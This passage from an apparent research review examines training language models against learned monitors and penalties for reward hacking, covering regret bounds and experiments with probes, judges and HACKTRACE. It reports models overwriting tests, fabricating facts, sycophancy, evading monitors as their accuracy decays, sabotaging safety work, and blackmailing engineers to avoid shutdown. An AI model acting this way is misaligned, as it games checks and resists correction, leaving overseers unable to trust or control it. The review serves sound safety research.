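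Meta's KL penalty was too weak to prevent such a shift by itself. Its weight β was 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Under the optimal policy for β = 0.01, a response that the reference policy gives 900 times less often than a good one would need to score only 0.07 higher to become the more common of the two. That is a small difference, because whitening gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1. But Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so training probably ended well before that optimum.

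New data help only while the policy still produces informative responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that errors become hard to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives. It adds that designers will struggle to detect over-optimisation without labelled examples from the regions the policy is exploring.

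More data from the original distribution may not help at all. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that training can miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data for the reward model, if that model can't represent human preferences exactly. For example, suppose the severity of an offence is x², where x measures its extent, but the model can only learn a straight line. On examples spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best line is x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. At x = 3, it gives 2.8 instead of 9. Adding more examples between 0 and 1 wouldn't change the line, but fitting it to examples between 2 and 3 instead would give 8.8 at x = 3.

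### Low average error and high regret

Regret here measures how much worse a trained policy scores than the best possible one, where a policy's score is its true reward minus the KL penalty. A learned reward can have a low average error on the reference policy's responses and still lead to high regret.

A simple model of good and bad responses in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate this for the coding assistant. Suppose an honest repair earns 0, and tampering earns 1 but should incur a penalty of 2, so its true reward is −1. Suppose also that the monitor misses all tampering of this kind, and that the reference policy tampers in 1 per cent of its responses. The penalised reward is then correct for 99 per cent of responses and too high by 2 for the rest, which gives a mean squared error of 0.01 × 2² = 0.04.

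With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the weight of tampering by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000. The trained policy tampers in

0.01 × 22,026 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 22,026) ≈ 99.6 per cent

of its responses. Its regret is about 1.45, of which 0.46 is the KL penalty and the rest is lost true reward. With β = 1, it would tamper in only 2.7 per cent of its responses, although the error on the reference policy's responses would be the same. That error is also easy to overlook. A random sample of 50 responses from the reference policy would contain no tampering about 60 per cent of the time.

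Dandapanthula and colleagues prove an upper bound that shows what the average error leaves out. Let h be the true reward and r the learned one, and let ρ be the distribution of the responses that people label. Then

regret ≤ (1/2β) · M · Var_ρ(h − r).

The last factor is the variance of the error on the labelled responses. M is a coverage factor, defined as the largest ratio of a response's probability under a trained policy to its probability under ρ. It is large if training can make some response much more common than it is in the labelled data. The trained policies include the optimum for r, for h, and for every weighted average of the two. The theorem assumes that the set of possible responses is finite, that ρ includes every response the reference policy can give, and that training reaches the exact optimum.

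In the example, tampering makes up 1 per cent of the labelled responses and 99.6 per cent of the trained policy's, so M is about 100. The variance is just under 0.04, and the bound is about 20, far above the actual regret of 1.45. A large bound means that the low error provides no useful guarantee, but it doesn't prove that training will go wrong.

Now suppose that half of the labelled responses are honest repairs and half are tampering. M can't exceed 2, because no probability can exceed 1, which is twice one half. The same monitor's mean squared error on these responses would be 2 instead of 0.04, so the designers would notice the problem. If they then improved the monitor until the variance of its error on this balanced sample was 0.04, the bound on regret would be 0.4.

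*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on error, using a related measure of coverage. Without further assumptions, poor coverage amplifies the error of any method in the worst case over problems with a given level of coverage.

A limit on the error for every response would remove this dependence on coverage. If the learned reward is never off by more than δ, any policy's score is off by at most δ, so the regret is at most 2δ. Designers can rarely establish such a limit for a language model, because it would also have to hold for responses that nobody has sampled.

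## Experiments that train language models against a learned penalty

Training a language model against a monitor directly tests how the monitor performs on responses that nobody has sampled yet. Three studies from 2026 do this with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, in settings where the researchers knew the loopholes in advance. Much larger models may behave differently, and Anthropic's study of its own production training mainly concerns how reward hacking affects other behaviour.

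### Three environments with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments. In each, the model can earn reward without doing the task properly:

- **Coding.** Passing the tests for a programming problem earns 3 points, and code that compiles earns 0.5. The model can overwrite the function that runs the tests.
- **Medical chat.** A patient's question ends by suggesting a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. Agreeing with a physician's answer earns 1 point, but agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion still earns 0.5.
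- **Biographies.** The reward combines the number of facts, the share of them that are true and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counts double, which encourages the model to invent some.

Wong and colleagues did not encourage the model to exploit these loopholes through prompts or preliminary training. They repeated each condition with ten seeds, which change the order of the training data. Training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for biographies. They described an earlier version of the coding environment and preliminary results in a December 2025 blog post.

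The penalties came from three kinds of monitor. The first was a probe trained on data from other settings. For the coding environment, for example, it was trained on examples of deception. The second was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3-235B, which was given a general description of reward hacking but not told about the loophole. The third was the simulated monitor with random errors, set to an accuracy of 90, 70 or 50 per cent. In the coding environment, a flagged response lost 3 points, as much as it could earn by passing the tests.

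A run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct responses, or if the model degenerated, meaning it solved less than half as many problems as before training.

### Random and systematic errors

The model hacked in all ten coding runs without a monitor, and still did in most runs with a penalty from the probe or the judge. After training against the judge, the model solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. After training against the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training. The simulated monitors with accuracies of 70 and 90 per cent suppressed hacks and preserved what the model learned at least as well as the probe and the judge.

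With the 90 per cent monitor, as noted earlier, hacking pays less than honest work. The point values show why. A hack earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, so on average it earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

By the time hacking starts to spread, an honest attempt succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and earns 1.55 points on average. If the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, this average falls by 0.3 to 1.25, the figure Wong and colleagues report. Because the monitor's errors are random, every kind of hack earns the same 0.8 points, and the policy cannot gain by switching from one to another.

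The same calculation works less well for the other monitors. This table applies it to each one, using its error rates before training and assuming that all its errors are random:

| Monitor | Hacks caught | False alarms | Reward for hacking | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
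| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

In the last three rows, hacking earns more reward on average than not hacking, even though none of them includes a systematic error. The probe caught too few hacks to deter them at this penalty, and with the judge the two average rewards were close. Evasion therefore doesn't fully explain why the probe and the judge failed. The 70 per cent monitor shouldn't have deterred hacking either, at least once the model could hack reliably. The model hacked in most runs with the realistic monitors, so matching their performance is an easy standard to meet.

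The probe and the judge became less accurate during training, which can't happen to a simulated monitor. This is better evidence that systematic errors matter.

### How the monitors lost accuracy

The probe lost accuracy in two stages. In every run with a probe penalty, the first hacks to spread were ones that the probe would have misjudged before training. The shift in internal states mentioned earlier came only after hacking had become common, and it lowered the probe's scores further. The policy first used hacks that were already outside the penalty's scope, and training then made that scope smaller. A check at the end of training would not have shown this order.

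Wong and colleagues measured the second stage by running the same text through the original model and the trained model and comparing the probe's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.24 lower on average for the trained model. The model's only feedback was its reward, so this change didn't require direct access to the probe.

A probe trained on actual hacks did much better. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. The policy didn't hack in any of them, and the probe's scores on fixed text didn't fall. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores fell by 0.32, about as much as those of the original probe. The seeds mainly changed the order of the data, so the full protection was very specific to the runs that supplied the examples. These runs also used a somewhat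 easier set of problems, which may have contributed to the low rate of hacking.

Another run shows why a lack of hacking can be misleading. Its penalty came from a probe with a low threshold, which at first flagged about 60 per cent of responses. These were all false alarms, because the policy never hacked. By step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing, but when Wong and colleagues tested it on a separate collection of hacks, the share it caught had fallen from 89 to 48 per cent. The pressure to avoid false alarms had made the probe much worse at recognising hacks that the policy hadn't yet tried.

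Accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which judge would work best. Of four judges, GLM 5.1 was the least accurate on the validation data, at 85.2 per cent, just behind Qwen3-235B at 85.7 per cent. But when used as a penalty during training, GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy than Qwen3-235B and led to less hacking. The trained model solved 19.4 per cent of problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7 per cent with Qwen3-235B. More capable judges generally performed better during training, although four judges are too few to establish a trend. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

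A second judge might not have revealed the problem. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalty fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of the other three judges, which were not used in the training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same responses. These estimates are imprecise (the 95 per cent interval for GLM 5.1 is 12 to 48), but all four judges evidently shared some weaknesses.

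### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues also set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for passing the tests, and varied the threshold at which the monitor flagged a response. They compared a fixed penalty with one proportional to the monitor's score, and with screening, which drops flagged responses from the update.

Penalties that were larger relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps were associated with less hacking later (correlation −0.65). They were also weakly associated with a larger fall in the probe's scores on fixed text (absolute correlation 0.24).

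The weakest penalties failed even without evasion. At half weight, a hack caught by the monitor would still earn 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, more than the average of 1.55 for an honest attempt. The model learned to hack without first learning to evade the monitor, which corresponds to accepting the penalty in the three-option model.

The strongest penalties caused a different failure. With a double-weight penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs degenerated: the model stopped solving problems and gave useless answers that drew little or no penalty. In the example that Wong and colleagues analyse, nearly all the flagged responses were false alarms. Here, raising λ made leaving the penalty's scope more rewarding than honest work, although the policy also stopped earning the test reward. Degeneration was otherwise rare, occurring in only 12 of the study's 670 training runs. Two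 of those runs used a different reward that gave partial credit for each test passed.

Screening puts no direct pressure on the monitor's score, because a dropped response brings neither reward nor penalty. When the monitor was a probe, screening completely prevented the fall in scores on fixed text, but hacks that the probe had missed from the start stayed in the update and could still spread. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

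### When honest work earns more

A designer can also leave the penalty unchanged and make honest work more rewarding. Qwen3-4B initially solved 20 per cent of the standard coding problems. Wong and colleagues assembled an easier set, of which it initially solved 49 per cent. Without a monitor, the model hacked in 60 per cent of runs on the easier set and in every run on the standard one. On the easier set, hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Extending those runs to 800 steps barely changed the rate, so it wasn't lower just because hacking started later.

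Without a monitor, the best policy was to hack, because a hack earned the full 3.5 points on every problem while an honest attempt could fail. Some runs never reached that policy, and the way GRPO compares responses may explain why. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. One hack among fifteen failures has an advantage of about 3.9. If seven of those failures were instead honest solutions that earned full reward, the hack's advantage would fall to 1, the same as each honest solution's.

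Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, tested the effect of scarce honest reward more directly. They trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with permission to rewrite the tests. In the first ten steps, both models often tried to rewrite them but usually failed. They then turned to honest solutions for about fifteen steps before returning to hacking with more success. Both models showed this pattern with all five seeds.

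Wu and Tang then limited how many correct responses could count towards each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to hacking. Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking on easier problems, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. The agreement with the other study is encouraging, but the two studies are not fully independent because Wu and Tang adapted their environment from the December 2025 post.

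### The improved designs

For medical chat and biographies, Wong and colleagues combined what they had learned from the coding experiments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some of the hardest prompts with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge, and they used the probe for screening instead of a penalty. The table compares hacking rates with those of models trained without a monitor:

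| Environment | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | no reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical chat | Judge | some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biographies | Probe | no reduction | about 9 points lower |
| Biographies | Judge | no reduction | 86.2 points lower |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and didn't change with the judge. The improved probe caught 75 per cent of sycophantic answers on the validation data, up from 18 per cent, but it also flagged 48 per cent of the honest ones. Such a high rate is more tolerable with screening, which discards flagged honest answers without penalising them.

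The biography probe caught 68 per cent of the false statements in its original test data but only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged in training. Using easier subjects and screening made its results slightly worse.

With the improved judge, almost no biographies counted as hacks under the study's definition, which requires a response to be very detailed and to have fewer than a fifth of its facts true. The average share of true facts rose to 32 per cent, from 9 per cent with the original judge, but a model trained without the loophole reached 49 per cent. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

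### Attempts and successes

Wong and colleagues used the true labels as an error-free monitor to screen every hack out of the update in a coding environment, but four of ten runs still hacked. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it overwrote the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. The update therefore still included failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct solutions that overwrote them anyway. Both became more common, along with full hacks.

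HACKTRACE, the monitor developed by Jiang and colleagues, is trained on labels that include unsuccessful exploit attempts. Monitors trained only on successful exploits did very badly at recognising attempts in tasks with editable tests, because the training data for those tasks contain 11,003 attempts but only 294 successful exploits. Labelling only the successes therefore leaves about 97 per cent of the attempts labelled as innocent. With read-only tests, where most attempts succeeded, the figure is 21 per cent, and the choice of label mattered much less.

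The small number of successful examples doesn't fully explain the problem. When Jiang and colleagues gave both kinds of monitor the same number of positive examples, those trained on attempts still did far better. The result also held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where monitors trained on attempts ranked an attempt above honest work on the same problem 84 to 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 45 to 70 per cent for monitors trained on successes.

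These comparisons concern detection. Jiang and colleagues did not train a policy against a monitor that had learned only from successes, so they didn't measure how much the labels matter once the monitor supplies a penalty.

### A penalty that held

Jiang and colleagues used HACKTRACE as a penalty while training Qwen3-8B. Like the probes in the other study, HACKTRACE reads the model's internal states, but they trained it on Qwen3-8B's own attempts at similar problems. The policy earned 1 point for passing the visible tests and lost λ times the monitor's score. For comparison, other runs used a penalty from a self-report probe, which reads the model's internal states after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully.

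The table gives results on problems outside the training set, averaged over steps 20 to 120. Cheating is a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and honest passes are a share of all attempts:

| λ | Cheating, HACKTRACE | Cheating, self-report | Honest passes, HACKTRACE | Honest passes, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
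| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

Across all settings, HACKTRACE penalties with a λ of 2 or 10 reduced the cheating share from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent. With smaller weights, the policy again cheated and incurred the penalty. At λ = 0.5, a shortcut that the monitor recognises with certainty still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns nothing. At λ = 1, the two earn the same.

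A newer version of HACKTRACE, trained on a more complete set of attempt labels, reduced the cheating share further, to 1.4 per cent at λ = 10 in the setting of the table. It also combined the evidence from individual tokens differently, so the improvement may not be due to the labels.

With longer training at λ = 1, the two monitors produced different results. Between steps 260 and 360, cheating fell to zero with HACKTRACE but was 50.9 per cent with the self-report probe. Before training, the self-report probe had been slightly better at recognising shortcuts, which again suggests that accuracy on existing data is a poor guide to how well a penalty will hold up.

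It is harder to assess how many honest solutions the penalties prevent. Strong penalties raised honest passes from 5–8 per cent of attempts to 27–32 per cent, because the policy no longer relied on shortcuts. But with the newer HACKTRACE and λ = 10, honest passes fell from about 30 per cent in the first 120 steps to 19.9 per cent between steps 260 and 360. With the self-report probe, refitted on the same labels, the later figure was 26.2 per cent, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. Jiang and colleagues don't make the other study's comparison with a policy trained where cheating was impossible, so the full loss of honest solutions is unknown.

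There is also some doubt about what counts as honest, because the language model GPT-5.4 both labelled the examples that trained the monitors and classified which passing solutions in the experiment were cheating. A shortcut that GPT-5.4 mislabels as honest could therefore escape both the penalty and the evaluation. A second language model's labels matched 95.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's on an earlier set of data, which is reassuring. Hidden tests provide a stricter check on the policy. Only 16 to 17 per cent of attempts both passed these tests and counted as honest, so many of the solutions counted as honest passes were wrong. Most of these may just contain bugs, but some could be unrecognised shortcuts.

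### A penalty that lost its accuracy

Jiang and colleagues also tried a much simpler monitor, which scores the final files by the words they contain. On existing data, it ranked a shortcut above honest work on the same problem about 95 per cent of the time. They used it as a penalty with λ = 10 and measured it on passing solutions from the policy being trained. By step 240, its chance of ranking a shortcut above an honest solution had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, far worse than guessing. It scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5, and cheating had returned to 46 per cent of passing solutions.

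A HACKTRACE monitor that was not used in this training still flagged 96 per cent of the shortcuts, so the policy had left the scope of the penalty but not that of the other monitor. This is a better result than the judges', whose accuracy fell together, probably because the two monitors here rely on different evidence (words and internal states), whereas the four judges were all language models working from the same prompt. However, the comparison rests on one evaded penalty, and another low-compute monitor, based on 22 features of the code and tests, kept cheating at 1.2 per cent over the same 240 steps.

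It is too early to conclude that penalties based on internal states are safe when the examples come from the right domain. Jiang and colleagues sampled eight attempts per step, or 960 over 120 steps and 2,880 in the longest runs. A 400-step run by Wong and colleagues sampled 102,400 responses, which gave the policy far more chances to find a gap in the monitor. The penalty in the HACKTRACE experiments was also up to ten times the reward for passing, compared with at most double in the other study. The stronger KL penalty that Jiang and colleagues mostly used is less likely to explain the difference in results, because cheating was only 2.8 per cent in runs where they reduced its weight to almost zero.

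The prompts are another reason for caution. When collecting their data, Jiang and colleagues told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and for read-only tests they explicitly allowed it to recognise the example inputs and print the answers. Without this permission, shortcuts on read-only tests fell from 22 per cent of attempts to 0.9 per cent. Shortcuts on editable tests remained about as common, and the existing monitors still detected most of them.

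### Penalising a shortcut signal

Wu and Tang based their penalty on a more general signal. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations outside coding, with one sentence in each pair describing an illegitimate shortcut and the other describing the task done properly. From 60 of these pairs, they calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of sentence, which gave them a direction. A response's shortcut score measures how far its internal states point in that direction. In unpenalised runs, the average score rose as hacking spread. Scores for similar directions representing deception and awareness of being tested tracked hacking less closely.

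Their method, Advantage Modification, changes each response's reward before GRPO computes the advantages. Let z be the shortcut score relative to the other responses in the group, in standard deviations. Only responses with a positive z lose reward, so a very low score earns no bonus. Wu and Tang tried two versions, with α as the strength of the penalty:

- additive: r′ = r − αz
- multiplicative: r′ = r · (1 − α·σ(z))

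Suppose a successful hack, worth 3.5 points, has z = 1, for which σ(z) is about 0.73. With α = 2, the additive version leaves it with 1.5 points, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles. The multiplicative version reduces it to about −1.6. With α = 1, the multiplicative version would leave it with 0.9, still more than an honest failure would get. At α = 2, the multiplicative version leaves no response with an above-average score (z > 0) a positive reward, because σ(z) is more than one half. This fits the drop that Wu and Tang found in Phi-4-mini's hacking rate, from 84.0 per cent at α = 1 to 24.9 per cent at α = 2.

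The table gives their main results at α = 2. They measured hacking on test problems where the model could rewrite the tests, and accuracy on the same problems where it could not:

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Loophole, additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
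| Loophole, multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole, no penalty | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative penalty restored most of the accuracy lost to hacking. Wu and Tang chose α from the results for Phi-4-mini, so the figures for Llama-3.2-3B are the fairer test. A relative score has no natural zero, and some responses in a group will usually score above average even if none of them hacks. This did little harm when the models trained without the loophole. Their accuracy was 15.0 and 6.8 per cent with the multiplicative penalty, almost the same as without the penalty.

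Wu and Tang don't make clear which internal state they use to compute the penalty's score. They write that they take the score from the state at the last token of the prompt, but that state would be the same for every response to the prompt, so it couldn't distinguish hacks from honest attempts. Their analysis of hacking describes scores from each response's own states, and the penalty presumably uses these too.

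Between 15 and 25 per cent of responses were still hacks. The penalty may have been too weak to prevent some hacks that the score detected, or the policy may have moved to hacks that the score rated too low. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely changed during ordinary training or training with the loophole, but they didn't repeat the check on models trained against the score, where the probes of Wong and colleagues became less accurate.

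## Whether the behaviour also changes where the penalty was never applied

The experiments by Wong and colleagues and the other small-model studies measured hacking on the kind of task where the penalty was applied. A developer also needs to know what the policy does on other tasks, such as when the coding assistant moves from contest problems to a company's codebase, where no monitor runs. If nothing there rewards tampering, the only question is whether the restraint it learned on contest problems carries over. If training continues in the codebase and tampering earns reward there, the restraint also has to persist despite that reward.

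Few experiments test either case with a learned penalty. Most of the evidence comes from safety training in general, from rewards for good conduct, and from a reward that accidentally encouraged a chatbot to mention goblins.

### Why anything carries over

A penalty applied only to contest problems can also change behaviour in the codebase, because all prompts share the network's parameters. An update that makes tampering less likely on one task also changes its probability on others. This effect does not appear in the formula for the optimal policy, where the probabilities for each prompt depend only on the rewards for that prompt. Under that formula, a penalty on contest problems does not change the optimal behaviour in the codebase.

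Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this effect in a network small enough to compute every probability exactly. The network answers 64 multiplication problems, and for each one the checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the accepted wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of the probability on accepted answers. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5 per cent, because training on the 63 problems where an answer was rejected also lowered its probability on the one where it was accepted. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16 per cent on average, with large differences between runs. When each problem had separate parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

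A simplified version of their analysis gives the direction of the push. Suppose a fraction u of tasks reward an offence with 1 point, the others give it nothing, the average reward is V, and the offence is equally common on every task. Training reinforces a response according to how far its reward exceeds the average, so the combined push on the offence is

u(1 − V) + (1 − u)(0 − V) = u − V.

If a tenth of the tasks reward the offence and V is 0.4, the push is −0.3, which discourages the offence even where it earns reward. Subtracting a penalty λ on the other tasks changes the push to u − V − (1 − u)λ, where V is now the average reward after the penalty. A larger λ can therefore strengthen transfer, although it did not affect the choice between leaving and complying in the three-option model.

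But this push weakens as it succeeds, because each task contributes in proportion to how often the policy still tampers on it. Once the policy has almost stopped tampering on penalised tasks, those tasks contribute almost nothing, while any task that rewards tampering continues to reinforce it. Shared parameters might then only delay tampering outside the penalty's scope. This is an inference from the formula, since the experiment had no separate penalty.

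The multiplication problems were also an easy case for transfer, because the correct answer always earned as much as the wrong one and the network lost no reward by avoiding the wrong one. Even so, the direction of the effect depended on the training step size. With the main training algorithm at the two largest step sizes, wrong answers that were accepted on only one problem became more common in all ten runs.

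### Safety training in chat and misbehaviour in agentic tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what else changes when a model learns to hack its reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about some reward hacks, through synthetic documents or its prompt, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those hacks earned reward. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by attempting to sabotage safety work. Researchers call this spread from narrow to wider misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

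Good behaviour didn't spread as readily. Safety training on chat-like prompts produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes actions over several steps. Using a more varied set of safety prompts was effective against this misbehaviour. The agentic tests gave no reward, so no reward directly opposed the safety training there, but the coding rewards had already produced the misbehaviour that safety training had to undo.

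Preventing the hacking also prevented the wider misalignment. A penalty from a reward-hack classifier can prevent hacking, as long as the classifier keeps detecting hacks while the policy changes. A policy that never learns to hack has no hacking behaviour to generalise to other environments. But the penalty's success wouldn't show that a penalty in one environment restrains a policy in another environment where hacking is rewarded.

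The UK AI Security Institute repeated part of this work with open models and tools. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty. When the models learned about the loopholes only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

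The wider misalignment was much less consistent than the hacking. Among the Olmo models that had learned about the loopholes from documents, average misbehaviour across the tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. Most of it came from one test that lets the model frame a colleague, which one model did 65 per cent of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Golechha and colleagues introduced a stricter grader after finding that the original graders sometimes counted a small model's gibberish or confusion as misalignment.

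The two studies also differ on some causes. In Anthropic's study, the synthetic documents alone didn't increase misalignment, but in the replication they increased it in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic also found that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable prevented much of the spread. The replication found no clear benefit from this, and two kinds of misbehaviour were most common with such prompts. The replication doesn't report testing the classifier penalty or later safety training, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about chat-like prompts.

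Anthropic found a similar gap in its released models. In fictional agentic scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this to the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4. It also reports that a scaled-down version of the safety training, run on a smaller model, reduced misbehaviour in these scenarios only slightly before the improvement levelled off.

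The researchers then added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation) to some of the chat environments. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were not useful for answering them. Models trained on the mixture improved faster in the agentic scenarios. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the longer post calls it substantial in the introduction and "small but significant" in the results.

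Chat data with different content could transfer well. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. After training on these, the model rarely misbehaved when it faced the dilemma itself and could act on it. Training on examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the test ones had reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding ethical reasoning to the responses reduced it to about 3 per cent. The advice conversations matched the best result from such examples with one twenty-eighth of the data.

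Training on situations similar to the test could also hide a remaining problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on synthetic versions of the scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a penalty might nearly eliminate test tampering on contest problems while the policy still tampers with tests in the codebase.

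Most of these experiments trained the model to copy good responses, so they provide little evidence about how a penalty would transfer. Kutasov and colleagues also explicitly say they are not claiming that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

### Rewards for beneficial traits

Transfer was much broader in an OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated conversations that test fifteen traits, among them truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, across twelve domains such as law, education and engineering. Each conversation comes with criteria for a good response. The conversations made up 5 per cent of one model's training, while a comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation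 on standard data alone.

The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

A narrower version used only health conversations, yet the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that offer a chance to hack, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less hacking. On a general test of misalignment, it improved by only 3.7 points, which could be due to noise.

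The conversations alone didn't cause the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the trait reward. Greater caution explains at most part of the difference. The model refused more often on the alignment evaluations (23.9 per cent of the time, up from 13.2), but it still improved on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

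This is the developer's own result, and many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI. Models may also behave better when they can tell that a prompt is a test. The trained model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, which should be harder to recognise as tests, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points.

The study also concerns rewards rather than penalties. For a single act, this difference matters little. Adding 1 point to every response without test tampering has the same effect as subtracting 1 point from every response with it, because the two schemes differ only by a constant. The trait reward differs from a tampering penalty mainly in how much it grades. Its criteria describe good conduct in difficult situations, whereas the penalty only separates responses that tamper from those that don't.

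If few tasks in the other 95 per cent of training rewarded deception or hacking, little of that training counteracted the trait training. The broad gains would then show that good conduct can spread, but not that it can persist when training rewards bad conduct.

### Goblins outside the personality that rewarded them

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward whose effects spread beyond the condition it applied to. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to play "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose, partly with a reward for that style. The reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them.

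The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. During training, however, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality prompt, where the reward had never applied, as in samples with it.

Mentions can grow by a similar factor in both conditions and still differ greatly in frequency. For example, they might rise from 10 to 40 per thousand responses with the prompt and from 0.13 to 0.5 per thousand without it (invented figures). A designer who looked only at the second pair of figures might conclude that the reward had changed behaviour only when the prompt was present. The growth may be similar because training raised the internal score for these words by about the same amount in both conditions. Language models convert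 score differences into ratios of probabilities, so equal increases would multiply both small frequencies by about the same factor.

The habit could also spread to later models through supervised fine-tuning, which used some of the model's responses as examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. The comparison within a single training run is therefore better evidence of direct transfer than the increase in mentions from one model to the next.

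Nothing in the account suggests that other rewards discouraged goblins, so the habit could spread unopposed. Also, a reward encouraged this habit, and restraint learned from a penalty may spread differently.

### Transfer against an opposing reward

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) penalised gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for complying with harmful requests in plain form and, in the same training run, rewarded it for complying when the requests came in a distinctive style. Half the training requests used that style. The rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 steps on new requests in the rewarded style, but barely rose on plain requests. The penalty on plain requests did not stop the model from learning to comply in the rewarded style.

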